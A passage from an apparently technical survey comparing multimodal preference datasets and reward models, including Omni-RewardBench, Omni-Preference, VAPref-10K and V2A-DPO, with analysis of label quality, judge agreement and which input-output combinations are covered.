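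Jin and colleagues built a second reward model, Omni-RewardModel-R1, which explains its reasoning before giving a verdict. They trained it on 10,000 of the pairs, about 3% of the data, rewarding it when its verdict matched the label. It scored 60.2%, compared with 55.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from.

### The other Omni-RewardBench

*Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a second benchmark with the same name, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026. Most of the team works at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and Ji, who led Align-Anything, is a co-author. Scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable.

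| | Jin and colleagues | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3,725 items | 1,375 items |
| Input | Text, sometimes with an image, video or recording | Text, sound and an image or video together |
| Responses | Text, images, video, audio and 3D objects | Text only |
| Standard | A written criterion for each item | Mainly whether the answer is correct |
| Labels | Three people | Eight models, then a human check |
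| Ties | Allowed | Not allowed |

Chan and colleagues took questions from four existing benchmarks and had eight models answer each one. Few models could handle all three kinds of input, so the others received written descriptions of the inputs they could not process. Eight evaluators, two of which had also written answers, then scored the responses using the correct answer as a reference. They combined the scores with a Borda count, in which each evaluator's top-scoring response gets 7 points, the next gets 6, and so on down to 0 for the last. They dropped responses on which the evaluators' scores varied too much, then paired the top remaining response with the bottom one. Graduate researchers in computer science reviewed every pair and kept only those on which people clearly agreed.

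This procedure produces reliable labels but few hard pairs, which probably helps explain the higher scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest at 83.8%, although its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 81.5% when the researchers reversed the order of the responses. GPT-4o scored 81.9%, working from written descriptions of the sound.

The benchmark scores appear to predict how useful a reward model is in practice. Chan and colleagues had reward models choose the best of up to 16 answers from MiniCPM-o-2.6. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated with the accuracy of the chosen answers at 0.94 on OmniBench and 0.72 on DailyOmni. The DailyOmni figure is fairer, because OmniBench supplied a fifth of the reward benchmark's questions.

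Chan and colleagues also found judges that ignored one of the inputs. When the question was whether water could be heard in a clip, one judge rejected the correct answer because the answer did not discuss the picture. But ignoring the sound seldom leads a judge to the wrong choice on the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right answer 80.7% of the time without the sound, only about three points lower than with it.

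## Omni-Preference: labels and explanations written entirely by models

Omni-RewardData includes some human labels, taken from older datasets such as HPD v2. In *Omni-RRM*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2026) used no human labels to train the reward model of the same name, which gives reasons for its choices. They trained it on Omni-Preference, a dataset of about 41,000 pairs of written answers to questions about images, videos and audio clips. Models wrote the answers, chose between them and explained each choice, and people only checked samples afterwards. Kong and colleagues argue that human labels cost too much to collect at scale, and that a moderate number of labels on which two different models agree can replace them.

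### From two answers to one label

For each question, a stronger and a weaker model each write an answer of up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. For videos, the pipeline samples 32 evenly spaced frames. In a five-minute clip, that is about one frame every nine seconds, which can miss a brief event.

Two teacher models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, then judge the pair separately. Each gives both answers an overall score from 0 to 10 and chooses A, B or "equal". It also writes a comparison of the answers on fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety, but doesn't score these dimensions. Under the scoring guide, the overall score depends mostly on how many dimensions have problems, so there is no obvious score for an answer that is excellent apart from one serious error, such as naming the wrong bird.

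Suppose the question is "What happens after the kettle whistles?" and the recording contains pouring water, then faint footsteps. Answer A, from the stronger model, mentions only the pouring, and answer B mentions only the footsteps. The table shows how different scores would affect this invented pair.

| Outcome | GPT-4o-mini (A, B) | Doubao-1.5-Pro (A, B) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agreement | 8, 5 | 8, 5 | A wins, 8 to 5, with one teacher's explanation |
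| Same winner, slightly different scores | 7, 6 | 8, 6 | A wins, 7.5 to 6, with a merged explanation |
| Conflict | 7, 6 | 6, 7 | Discarded |
| One teacher calls a tie | 7, 7 | 8, 6 | Discarded |

The final scores in the second row differ by less than 2, which makes this a hard pair by Kong and colleagues' definition. About 28% of the dataset, or 11,500 pairs, is hard.

The paper is inconsistent about pairs where the teachers choose the same winner but give very different scores. The main text describes discarding these pairs, while the appendix describes keeping them and averaging the scores. Anyone rebuilding the dataset should check the code.

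Other rules remove near-duplicates, pairs in which both answers are poor, explanations that contradict the choice of winner, and pairs in which one response is only a refusal. The last rule weakens the safety dimension, because pairs in which one model refuses a dangerous request and the other complies would be among the most useful for teaching safety.

### Why the stronger model does not win automatically

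The table lists the models that wrote the answers and how often each teacher preferred the weaker model's answer. The pair counts are totals for each modality after filtering.

| Modality | Stronger model | Weaker model | GPT-4o-mini preferred weaker | Doubao-1.5-Pro preferred weaker | Pairs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image (17,000) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 14.0% | 16.9% | 16.6% |
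| Image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.6% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| Video (12,200) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 11.3% | 16.8% | 19.4% |
| Audio (11,800) | R1-AQA-7B | Qwen2-Audio-7B | 18.1% | 20.2% | 21.1% |
| Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen2-Audio-7B | 28.8% | 25.1% | 26.6% |
| Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 31.9% | 28.4% | 28.7% |

When GPT-4o-mini compared answers from the two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, it preferred the smaller model's answer in 32% of pairs and called another 12% equal. Always labeling the stronger model's answer the winner would be cheaper than using teachers, but it would have contradicted GPT-4o-mini in 36% of the pairs where it picked a winner. For pairs with LLaVA-1.5-7B, an old model, this rule would rarely change the label.

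Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the shortcut can still work for training a model that generates text, even if some labels are wrong, as long as the preferred answers are better on average. They paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one and always labelled the larger model's answer as preferred. These labels matched GPT-4o's preferences 80.5% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on them with DPO averaged 63.4 across 11 tests, compared with 62.9 when trained on GPT-4o's labels.

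A reward model has less room for such errors, because it has to judge individual pairs. If the larger model always won, the reward model could score well just by recognising that model's style, the same risk as with Gemini's answers in Align-Anything-200K. Training can also greatly exaggerate a small difference. When Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer answers with three bold headings over answers with two, its average rose from 5.9 headings per answer to 81.1. Any difference between a strong and a weak model, such as answer length, could grow in the same way. Using teachers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since both teachers still preferred Qwen2.5-VL-7B to LLaVA-1.5-7B more than 90% of the time.

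### What the discarded pairs might have taught

The pipeline discards between 10% and 29% of pairs, depending on which models wrote the answers. It discards the most in audio, where the teachers also preferred the weaker model most often. The filter probably removes many of the closest comparisons, as when Jin and colleagues removed disputed pairs.

Kong and colleagues reply that human spot checks of the conflicts found mostly hallucinated, malformed or inconsistent outputs, though they give no figures. *PADMÉ* (2026), which concerns judges of AI agents, offers some support. Its filter removed pairs on which people disagreed, but people were not significantly more confident about the remaining pairs. The check covered only 150 pairs, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

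Many of the discarded pairs are ties rather than conflicts. GPT-4o-mini called 11.5% of the image pairs from the two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL equal, which would account for about two thirds of the 16.6% discarded. A builder could keep these pairs by adding a third label for ties, as Jin and colleagues did in their test set.

Other teams handle doubtful or uninformative pairs differently. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) starts from existing labels and reverses those that two reward models together contradict. People agreed with 92% of the reversals, but with only 57% when a single weaker reward model made the decisions. *R3* (2025) first drops examples with incorrect predictions as unreliable. It then drops easy ones, which a small model gets right five times out of five, cutting the set from about 14,000 examples to 4,000. Omni-Preference has no original labels to reverse, but its builders could send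 the conflicts to people, or remove some of the easy LLaVA pairs.

### Two teachers can make the same mistake

Agreement between two teachers is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Kong and colleagues chose models from different companies for this reason, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that this helps less than one might expect. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies.

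Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same problem in models that judge pairs of text responses. They estimate how many independent judges a group is worth with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, so two of them are worth about 1.4 independent judges. A leading model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07, which makes them worth nearly 1.9. Replacing GPT-4o-mini and Doubao-1.5-Pro with two of today's best models would therefore probably improve the labels, but the teachers' agreement might reveal fewer of the remaining mistakes. Independence isn't everything, though. In the same study, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had highly correlated errors, yet their majority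 vote was right 93.3% of the time on one test, compared with 91.5% for a more varied group of 11 judges.

The best direct evidence on the accuracy of Omni-Preference's labels is a human audit of 300 pairs, 100 for each modality. Four annotators with graduate-level experience reviewed every pair, and their majority choice matched the label in 82% of image pairs, 82% of video pairs and 85% of audio pairs. Overall agreement was 83%, with a margin of error of about four points because the sample was small.

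This result suggests that the teachers share errors. If they conflicted on 10% of pairs, and people would reject 17% of the labels on the rest, both teachers would be wrong on about 15% of all pairs. Two equally accurate teachers that made unrelated mistakes would both be wrong on only about 4%. The real overlap may be smaller, because roughly half the audited pairs were hard and a split human vote counted against the label. Kong and colleagues do not report separate audit results for hard and easy pairs, so readers cannot tell whether the labels on close comparisons are reliable.

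### Results on four tests

Kong and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Omni to imitate the complete records, including the explanations, and then used reinforcement learning to improve its choices. They also trained a version without the explanations, called Omni-RM. The table shows the percentage of test pairs on which each model chose the labelled winner.

| Model | VL-RewardBench (image) | Multimodal RewardBench (image) | ShareGPT-V (video) | Audio-HH-RLHF (audio) | Average |
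|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one of the teachers | 59.8 | 61.9 | 53.9 | 58.2 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, before training | 57.8 | 57.5 | 66.3 | 62.4 | 61.0 |
| Omni-RM-7B, without explanations | 64.0 | 60.6 | 68.7 | 64.3 | 64.4 |
| Omni-RRM-7B, with explanations | 67.1 | 72.9 | 80.2 | 66.8 | 71.8 |

Omni-RRM-7B improved on its starting model by 10.8 points and came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 72.0. The gain is listed in the paper's abstract as "17.7% absolute", but 17.7% is the relative improvement. The average gain was 12 points on hard test pairs, where the comparison is close, and 6.6 on easy ones. This suggests the hard pairs left after filtering were still useful.

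Surprisingly, GPT-4o-mini did worse on average than the model it helped to teach, even before that model was trained. The other teacher, a vision version of Doubao-1.5, may have supplied much of the useful information. It scored between 68% and 77% on the image and video tests, but Kong and colleagues list no audio score for it.

The two headline results are also weaker evidence of human preferences than they appear. ChatGPT scored the answers in ShareGPT-V, although Kong and colleagues describe them as rated by people. In *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), who built the source data, gave ChatGPT captions instead of the videos. GPT-4V had written these captions from ten frames of each video. The 80.2% therefore measures agreement with an older model's judgements, and only on pairs with a large difference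 in score.

Audio-HH-RLHF does have human labels, but it comes from a text dataset. Kong and colleagues turned the prompts into synthetic speech, so the test has no background noise, music or natural variation between speakers. Omni-RRM-7B scored 66.8% on the spoken version and 69.8% on the written one. The audio test therefore mainly measures how well a model judges text replies to clearly spoken questions, as Kong and colleagues partly acknowledge. They hadn't found a suitable test based on real recordings.

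A comparison with LLaVA-Critic, an older public dataset of judgements about image answers, somewhat supports the paper's case for quality over quantity. With equal numbers of examples, a model trained by imitation on Omni-Preference scored 60.5% on VL-RewardBench, against 58.3% for one trained on LLaVA-Critic. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 68.0% and 58.8%, but the two datasets used different reward rules at that stage, so the first comparison is fairer.

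### What the explanations add

Including the explanations raised the average score by 7.4 points. The gain was about 12 points on Multimodal RewardBench and ShareGPT-V, but only about 3 on the other two tests. Human-written feedback also improved results for Align-Anything-200K, but the responses changed too in that comparison. The Omni-Preference versions with and without explanations used the same training pipeline, so the explanations are a more likely cause of the gain.

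The improvement probably does not come from the model reasoning before it chooses, because the published format puts the scores and the winner before the explanation. Reversing this order might help further. *Flex-Judge* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge trained to explain first with one trained to choose first. On VL-RewardBench, the first scored 48.6% and the second 39.3%.

A correct choice can still come with a bad explanation. In the human audit of Omni-Preference, an explanation passed if at least three of the four annotators accepted it, and 79% passed. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar problem in judgements of text. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right response but gave a flawed critique in 26% of cases, and a much smaller model did so in 44%.

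Omni-RRM's training does little to prevent this. During reinforcement learning, 30% of the reward depends on the explanation. Most of that portion only requires some text under each of the five dimensions, and the rest depends on comparative words, such as "better" and "than", that support the chosen winner. An explanation could say that answer A is better because it mentions the footsteps, and earn the full explanation reward even if answer A doesn't mention them. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that scores the model's reasons by how well they match human reasons, and gives zero if the choice is wrong. A lucky guess with poor reasons then earns little, but the rule requires human reasons to compare against.

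### Whether one modality helps another

Kong and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter version on different parts of the dataset. The first row of the table shows the model before training.

| Training pairs | VL-RewardBench (image) | ShareGPT-V (video) | Audio-HH-RLHF (audio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 58.1 | 58.7 |
| Audio only | 52.4 | 65.8 | 63.8 |
| Image and audio | 55.7 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
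| Video and audio | 53.0 | 66.7 | 64.0 |
| All three | 58.5 | 67.4 | 65.1 |

They conclude that each modality helps the others, and training on all three does give the best result in every column. But the full dataset has about three and a half times as many pairs as the audio part alone, and they do not say whether they matched the number of training pairs. The 1.3-point gain on audio could therefore come from having more examples. Adding only images or only video to the audio pairs changed the audio score by 0.3 points or less.

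Transfer is clearest in the video column. Training on audio alone produced 7.7 of the 9.3 points gained on video, and leaving out the video pairs lowered the score by only 0.4 points. Without image pairs, however, the model did no better on the image test than before training. No run left out audio, so the table doesn't show how much the audio pairs contribute to the full mixture.

As in the experiments by Jin and colleagues, the judges probably transfer a general ability to compare written answers. Ko and colleagues found that only about 1,000 text examples with model-written explanations can teach it. After this training, one judge's score rose from 36.3% to 48.6% on VL-RewardBench and from 37.6% to 44.8% on comparing generated videos.

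Text training helped much less with judging how generated speech sounds. On BVCC, a set of human ratings of speech quality, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.08 with people's ratings, compared with 0.90 for a specialised model. Omni-Preference would not obviously fill this gap, because its audio pairs compare written answers about recordings. It contains no judgements of whether a generated voice sounds natural, a generated image looks right or a generated video moves convincingly.

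## VAPref-10K: comparing videos that come with sound

Align-Anything-200K treats generated video and generated audio as separate tasks, but newer generators such as Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2 produce the picture and soundtrack together (T2VA). Huang, Tu and colleagues, based mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai, built VAPref-10K for such generators and published it in *VA-Judger* in August 2026. The dataset holds about 10,300 comparisons in which people watched two clips made from the same prompt and chose the better one. The researchers used it to train a reward model, also called VA-Judger.

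### Why separate scores for picture and sound fail

Good scoring models already exist for pictures and for sound, but adding their scores does not measure whether the sound belongs to the event on screen. Suppose the prompt asks for a kettle that whistles as it boils. A clip with a beautiful picture of a kettle and a clean recording of a train whistle would score well on both. A third score, for how well the soundtrack matches the prompt, might detect the wrong whistle, but it would not detect a kettle whistle that plays at the wrong time.

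Suppose the picture has two versions, with steam appearing after two seconds in one and after four in the other, and there are two soundtracks, with the whistle starting at two seconds or at four. People prefer the early whistle with the first picture and the late whistle with the second. If the total score is r(v, a) = f(v) + g(a) for picture v and soundtrack a, the first preference requires g(early) > g(late) and the second requires g(early) < g(late). Adding separate picture and sound scores therefore can't reproduce both preferences, however good each score is.

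Some automatic metrics do compare picture with sound, but they have blind spots of their own. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AVC-Reward*, a later paper that shares two authors with *VA-Judger*, describe several:

- ImageBind measures the overall similarity of picture and sound, which can stay high when most of the clip matches and one event has the wrong sound.
- Synchformer estimates how far the soundtrack runs ahead or behind. It uses the whole mix, so background music or a narrator can distort the estimate.
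- AV-Align matches the start of each sound to a peak in movement, and may penalise a perfectly sensible doorbell that rings off screen.

### From real clips to prompts

Huang and colleagues started with 10,173 real clips from YouTube, Bilibili, films and television series, trimmed to 5 to 10 seconds. The clips show conversations, voice-over narration, music, cinematic ambience, environmental events and talks. Qwen3.5-Omni, a model that takes video and audio as input, generated a caption for each clip. These captions were full of timestamps and fragments, so a text model rewrote them as continuous descriptions that kept the speech, the sounds and their connection to the picture. Filtering reduced the resulting 10,083 prompts to about 9,000.

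Real footage is a good source of prompts because its sounds and actions naturally occur together. Someone inventing prompts might forget background sounds such as the hum of a café. Mistakes in the captions do little harm because annotators compare the generated clips with the written prompt, not with the original footage.

The prompts can be very long. One published example uses more than 300 words to describe two schoolgirls in a café, including their name badges, the lemon slices on their glasses and two lines of Japanese spoken by a woman off screen. An annotator has to check dozens of details in a few seconds of video, without being told whether a missing lemon slice matters more than a garbled voice.

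### Easy pairs and hard pairs

| Pool | Pairs | How the pairs were made | Who chose the winner | Part of the 10,300? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy training pairs | 4,390 | Two different models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |
| Hard training pairs | 9,146 | Mostly one model with two random seeds | People | Yes |
| Benchmark | 1,150 | A mixture, described below | People | Yes |

The "10K" in VAPref-10K refers to the 10,296 pairs in the hard set and the benchmark combined. The training set has 9,146 human comparisons. Its clips come from three open models, LTX-2, Ovi and daVinci-MagiHuman. The other five generators in the paper appear only in the benchmark.

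Every easy pair includes a clip from Ovi. The other clip usually comes from LTX-2, which did much better in the team's early tests, or from daVinci-MagiHuman for some dialogue and voice-over prompts. These pairs give a reward model clear examples to start from, but it could get most of the labels right by always rejecting Ovi's clip.

The hard pairs largely remove that shortcut. Both clips in a hard pair come from the same model and prompt but use different random seeds, which set the noise the generator starts from. Both kettles then have the same general style, and the judge has to notice that one whistle starts too soon. Omni-Preference, by contrast, paired answers from stronger and weaker models and identified the hard pairs afterwards from their scores. "Hard" in VAPref-10K describes how a pair was made, so some hard pairs are probably easy to judge, such as when one seed produces a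 complete failure. As with Align-Anything's Chameleon pairs, the labels don't reveal faults that both clips share.

### What the annotators recorded

For each hard pair, annotators chose the better clip and marked which of five dimensions had decided their choice: match with the prompt, consistency between picture and sound, audio quality, video quality, and completeness and coherence. They did not score the clips, because people use numerical scales differently.

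Developers learn more from these marks than from a bare choice, and annotators need far less effort to make them than to write a critique. If an annotator prefers the second kettle and marks only consistency between picture and sound, the developer knows that sharpness was not the reason. But the developer can't tell whether the losing clip had a late whistle or the sound of a train.

The published benchmark labels allow only "video 1 is better" or "video 2 is better". *AVGen-Bench* (2026), which supplied the prompts for part of the benchmark, lets its annotators choose "Tie" when they compare voices. That option would be particularly useful when both clips come from the same model. If annotators had to pick a winner every time, some of the hard labels are close to random.

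### Where Gemini could stand in for people

Huang and colleagues ran two pilot studies, each with 200 pairs, to test whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could label the data. It agreed with people on 80% of the easy pairs and 60% of the hard ones, with margins of error of about six points for the easy pairs and seven for the hard ones. Gemini was therefore clearly useful on easy pairs but not much better than chance on hard ones.

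The researchers therefore had Gemini label the easy pairs and people label the hard ones. If the pilot figure holds for the whole easy pool, people would disagree with about 880 of Gemini's 4,390 labels. That is a lot of noise, but this stage was mainly meant to teach the reward model the format of a judgement and the most obvious differences in quality.

The hard pairs needed written reasons as well as human labels, because VA-Judger gives each clip a score from 1 to 10 on every dimension, with a short reason, before it picks a winner. The annotators had not written any reasons, so Gemini wrote complete judgements of the hard pairs, and Huang and colleagues kept only those that picked the same winner as the human label. This left 4,436 explanations, equal to 49% of the number of hard pairs.

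Checking that Gemini picked the same winner as people doesn't show that its explanation is correct. Suppose Gemini detected the decisive difference in 20% of the hard pairs and chose at random on the rest. It would agree with people 60% of the time, as in the pilot, and two thirds of the surviving explanations would come from random choices that happened to match. The true share is probably lower, because some of the disagreements must be human mistakes, but many of the explanations could still be wrong. VA-Judger's own reasons can also be strange. In the café example, one criticism of a clip is that it "uses a real-name actress for the voiceover instead of an adult woman".

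The last stage of training, reinforcement learning, makes better use of the human marks. Half of the reward depends on choosing the right clip, and half on whether the dimension scores fit the reasons people marked. When people chose a clip for its sound, VA-Judger loses part of the reward if it gives the other clip a higher audio score. This is a stricter test than the one used to train Omni-RRM, but it still checks only the scores, so a bad sentence next to a good score isn't penalized.

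### How well the trained model predicts human choices

The benchmark, *VA-Judger-Bench*, has 400 easy pairs, 250 "in-domain" pairs that resemble the hard training data, and 500 "out-of-domain" pairs. The out-of-domain clips come from five closed models absent from the training data: Kling 2.6, Wan 2.6, Sora 2 and two versions of Veo 3.1. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge matched the human choice.

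| Judge | Easy | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioBox (sound quality) | 58.5 | 50.0 | 44.0 | 50.4 |
| VideoAlign (video quality) | 62.3 | 53.2 | 48.4 | 54.3 |
| Javis Score (match of picture and sound) | 60.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 57.0 |
| CLAP (match of prompt and sound) | 51.3 | 52.0 | 66.2 | 57.9 |
| Seven metrics combined | 67.0 | 58.0 | 52.4 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni, before training | 63.3 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 57.8 |
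| + easy pairs | 72.0 | 59.2 | 56.2 | 62.3 |
| + hard pairs | 74.5 | 63.6 | 60.2 | 65.9 |
| + reinforcement learning (VA-Judger) | 76.3 | 66.0 | 63.4 | 68.4 |

The seven metrics that Huang and colleagues chose to represent the main types scored between 50% and 57% overall. The best way of combining them was to put all seven on a common scale and take the average, which scored 58.7%. A simple majority vote scored 55.5%.

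The gains from each stage suggest that the human labels were worth collecting. Training on Gemini's easy pairs raised accuracy by almost nine points on the easy split but by only about one point on the closed models. The hard pairs then added four points on the closed models. Some of that gain could come from longer training, since the paper does not include a version trained for the same time on additional easy pairs.

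VA-Judger's overall accuracy of 68.4% also depends on the share of easy pairs, which make up 35% of the benchmark. Without them, its accuracy is 64.3%.

On the out-of-domain pairs, which come from closed models, CLAP matched people's preferences more often than VA-Judger (66.2% to 63.4%), even though it doesn't use the picture. The difference is only 14 pairs out of 500, and CLAP is one of dozens of metrics in the paper's appendix, so its lead may be luck. But luck is unlikely to explain why CLAP scored 16 points above chance, especially as it was close to chance on the other two splits. Luck is also unlikely to explain the result for AudioBox's production-quality score, which matched people on only 36.2% of the out-of-domain pairs. Reversing its choices would give 63.8%, about as good as VA-Judger.

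One possible reason is that the five closed models have consistently different soundtracks. If people tend to prefer one company's clips, any measure that happens to separate that company's sound from the others will appear to predict preferences well, or to get them consistently wrong. Breaking the results down by pair of models would test this. The in-domain split is less prone to this problem because most hard pairs come from a single model.

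### A better generator with worse timing

Twenty participants preferred LTX-2 trained with VA-Judger's scores in 62.3% of three-way choices, against 27.6% for a version trained on separate metrics and 10.1% for the original. But the preferred version's timing error, as measured automatically by DeSync, rose from 0.43 to 0.59. It fell to 0.23 in the version trained on separate metrics, which included DeSync.

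VA-Judger may get too few frames to judge fine timing. In supervised training, it received at most 12 frames per video, or about one every 0.4 seconds for a five-second clip, so it could easily miss a whistle that starts a fifth of a second early.

Rewarding only timing can cause the opposite problem. In *SyncReward*, Guan, Ba and colleagues (2026) trained a generator for synchronisation alone. In one example, the singing matched the singer's mouth better after training, but the instrument named in the prompt was missing. A developer could use VA-Judger for the overall choice and add a separate timing score, as long as neither dominates.

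### What 68.4% means depends on how often people agree

Huang and colleagues do not report how many people judged each pair or how often those people agreed. Agreement can't be calculated from the public benchmark either, because each record contains the prompt, the two videos and a single final choice, without the marked dimensions or any information about annotators. This makes 68.4% hard to interpret, because if people rarely agree on these clips, even a perfect judge could not score much higher.

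Studies of similar material report very different levels of agreement:

- In *IsoVRBench* (2026), people comparing videos from three closely matched generators agreed on 59.4% of choices.
- Wu and colleagues had three people rate each clip for consistency between picture and sound. Their agreement implies a human ceiling of 75.6% on all pairs, and 92.0% on pairs with a clear difference in rating.
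- In *OmniVR* (2026), 12 people compared restored archive footage with sound. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.67. For evenly split choices between two options, this corresponds to agreement of about 84%.

The formula used earlier for Align-Anything's annotators shows how much this matters. If one clip in each pair really is better, one person supplied each label, and people and VA-Judger make mistakes independently of each other, the same score of 68.4% could mean any of the following.

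| Agreement between people | Expected score of a perfect judge | Pairs on which VA-Judger is really right |
|---|---|---|
| 59.4% | 72% | 92% |
| 75.6% | 86% | 76% |
| 84% | 91% | 72% |

In the first row, VA-Judger's accuracy is close to the highest that these labels can measure, and in the last it is wrong on more than a quarter of the pairs. The first row is probably closest to the truth for pairs from the same model, and the last for easy pairs, although nobody has measured either. Gemini's 60% on hard pairs is uncertain for the same reason. Gemini may have been a poor judge, or people may have disagreed with each other almost as often as Gemini disagreed with the labels. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that it was a poor judge, at least of consistency between picture and sound, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.6% on their clear pairs, where the human ceiling is 92.0%.

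Since the benchmark clips are public, anyone could fill this gap by having a few people relabel the 250 in-domain pairs. If each clip lasts ten seconds, watching every pair once would take less than an hour and a half.

Labels can be useful even when annotators often disagree, as long as several people judge each clip. Guan and colleagues had five professionals rate the synchronisation of each of about 80,000 generated clips on a three-point scale. Annotators gave the same rating only 52–55% of the time, with a kappa of 0.23. Yet after training on the combined ratings, Qwen3-Omni, which was also VA-Judger's starting model, ordered pairs of new clips correctly 77–83% of the time, depending on the type of sound, up from 59–71% before training. These scores are not comparable with VA-Judger's, because synchronisation is a narrower question than overall preference and the test used only pairs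 with different average ratings. But they do suggest that it would be worth having a second and third person judge each hard pair.

### V2A-DPO: when the picture stays the same

The problem is simpler when a model only adds sound to an existing video. Both responses then share the same picture, so any score for the picture alone cancels out, leaving only the soundtrack and how well it fits the video to compare. For this task, Chan, Gang and colleagues built a dataset of about 46,000 automatically scored pairs and 2,000 human preference pairs in *V2A-DPO* (March 2026).

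People first rated 10,000 generated soundtracks for 2,000 videos as "Good", "Medium" or "Bad". The researchers then trained a small network, AudioScore, to predict these ratings from five automatic measures: match with the picture, match with the text, timing, general sound quality and speech quality. For each of 50,000 further videos, a generator produced five soundtracks. The one AudioScore found most likely to be "Good" became the preferred response, and the one it found most likely to be "Bad" became the rejected response. Filtering reduced the resulting 50,000 pairs to 46,000.

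Choosing the best and worst of five soundtracks produces mostly easy pairs. Chan and colleagues measured how far apart each pair was by averaging the difference in the soundtracks' probability of being "Good" and the difference in their probability of being "Bad". If the winner has probabilities of 0.90 and 0.02 and the loser has 0.10 and 0.80, the result is 0.79. About 81% of pairs exceeded the threshold of 0.7 and went into the first stage of DPO training. The second stage used the closer pairs, along with all the human pairs, which were included to teach aesthetic appeal that AudioScore could not measure.

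This method produces 48,000 training pairs from about 12,000 human judgements, whereas VAPref-10K needs at least one human judgement for every comparison. However, most of the 48,000 pairs can only reflect what the five measures detect, so a soundtrack with a subtle fault that all five miss may well become the preferred response.

Training on the pairs improved MMAudio, an open model that adds sound to video. Its average timing error fell from 0.44 to 0.35 seconds, and its scores for sound quality and for the match with the picture rose. But AudioScore uses all three metrics to pick the winners, so some improvement on them was almost guaranteed. The 15% improvement on a measure of how closely the generated audio resembles real recordings is better evidence, because AudioScore does not use that measure. Chan and colleagues report only automatic metrics for the trained models, so a blind listening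 test is still needed to find out whether people prefer the new soundtracks.

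## Which combinations of input and output are covered

Four modalities form 15 non-empty sets, such as text alone or an image with audio. An any-to-any model could take any of these sets as input and produce any of them as output, which makes 225 combinations. Align-Anything-200K covers 8 of them. VAPref-10K adds one more, text to video with audio (T2VA), and the other three datasets add none, so the five datasets cover 9 of the 225 combinations, or 4%.

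That figure makes coverage look worse than it is, because few people will send a model a video, a photo and a recording and ask for all three back. A fairer grid has 16 cells, pairing four kinds of prompt (text alone, or text with one image, video or audio clip) with four kinds of response (text, image, video or audio).

### The five datasets on a grid of 16

The table shows how many preference pairs each dataset has for each combination of input and output. The Align-Anything figures are estimates that assume its 85,600 public rows have the same mix of tasks as the full dataset.

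| Input | Text output | Image output | Video output | Audio output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Align-Anything 14,000; Omni-RewardData 74,277 | Align-Anything 14,000; Omni-RewardData 70,008 | Align-Anything 4,000; Omni-RewardData 11,795 | Align-Anything 5,000 |
| Text and image | Align-Anything 18,000; Omni-RewardData 161,302; Omni-Preference 17,000 | – | – | – |
| Text and video | Align-Anything 4,000; Omni-Preference 12,200 | – | – | – |
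| Text and audio | Align-Anything 14,000; Omni-Preference 11,800 | – | – | – |

Three collections fall outside the grid because their responses mix modalities. Align-Anything's eighth task, TI2TI, has about 12,000 pairs of responses that combine text and images. InterMT has 32,459 sets of annotations on the same kind of response, and VAPref-10K has 10,296 pairs of videos with sound.

Align-Anything fills seven cells, and the other datasets only add pairs to those seven. In every filled cell, either the prompt or the response is text alone. In the nine empty cells, a user supplies an image, video or recording and wants one of these back, such as when asking a model to add snow to a clip or answer a spoken question aloud.

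The covered combinations also vary widely in size. Together the datasets hold about 196,000 pairs with text and image input and text output (TI2T), but only about 5,000 with text input and audio output (T2A).

### Specialised datasets for the other nine cells

Teams working on single tasks have filled most of the gap. The table shows the main published data for the nine cells as of December 2026. Small or private datasets may still exist for cells marked "None found".

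| Task | Everyday example | Judged by people | Labelled automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI2I | Removing strangers from a holiday photo | 200,000 pairs | 100,000 examples |
| TI2V | Making a child's drawing of a dragon fly | 4,932 pairs | 12,000 pairs |
| TI2A | Composing a tune for a painting | None found | None found |
| TV2I | Making a thumbnail for a cooking video | Rankings of about 11 thumbnails per video | None found |
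| TV2V | Turning a sunny clip into a snowy one | 5,049 scored edits; 863 pairs | Real edits paired with altered copies |
| TV2A | Adding footsteps to a silent clip | 2,000 pairs | 46,000 pairs |
| TA2I | Drawing the bird heard in a recording | None found | None found |
| TA2V | Making a portrait speak recorded words | 65,574 pairs of animated 3D faces; 10,000 labelled portrait videos | 410,000 pairs |
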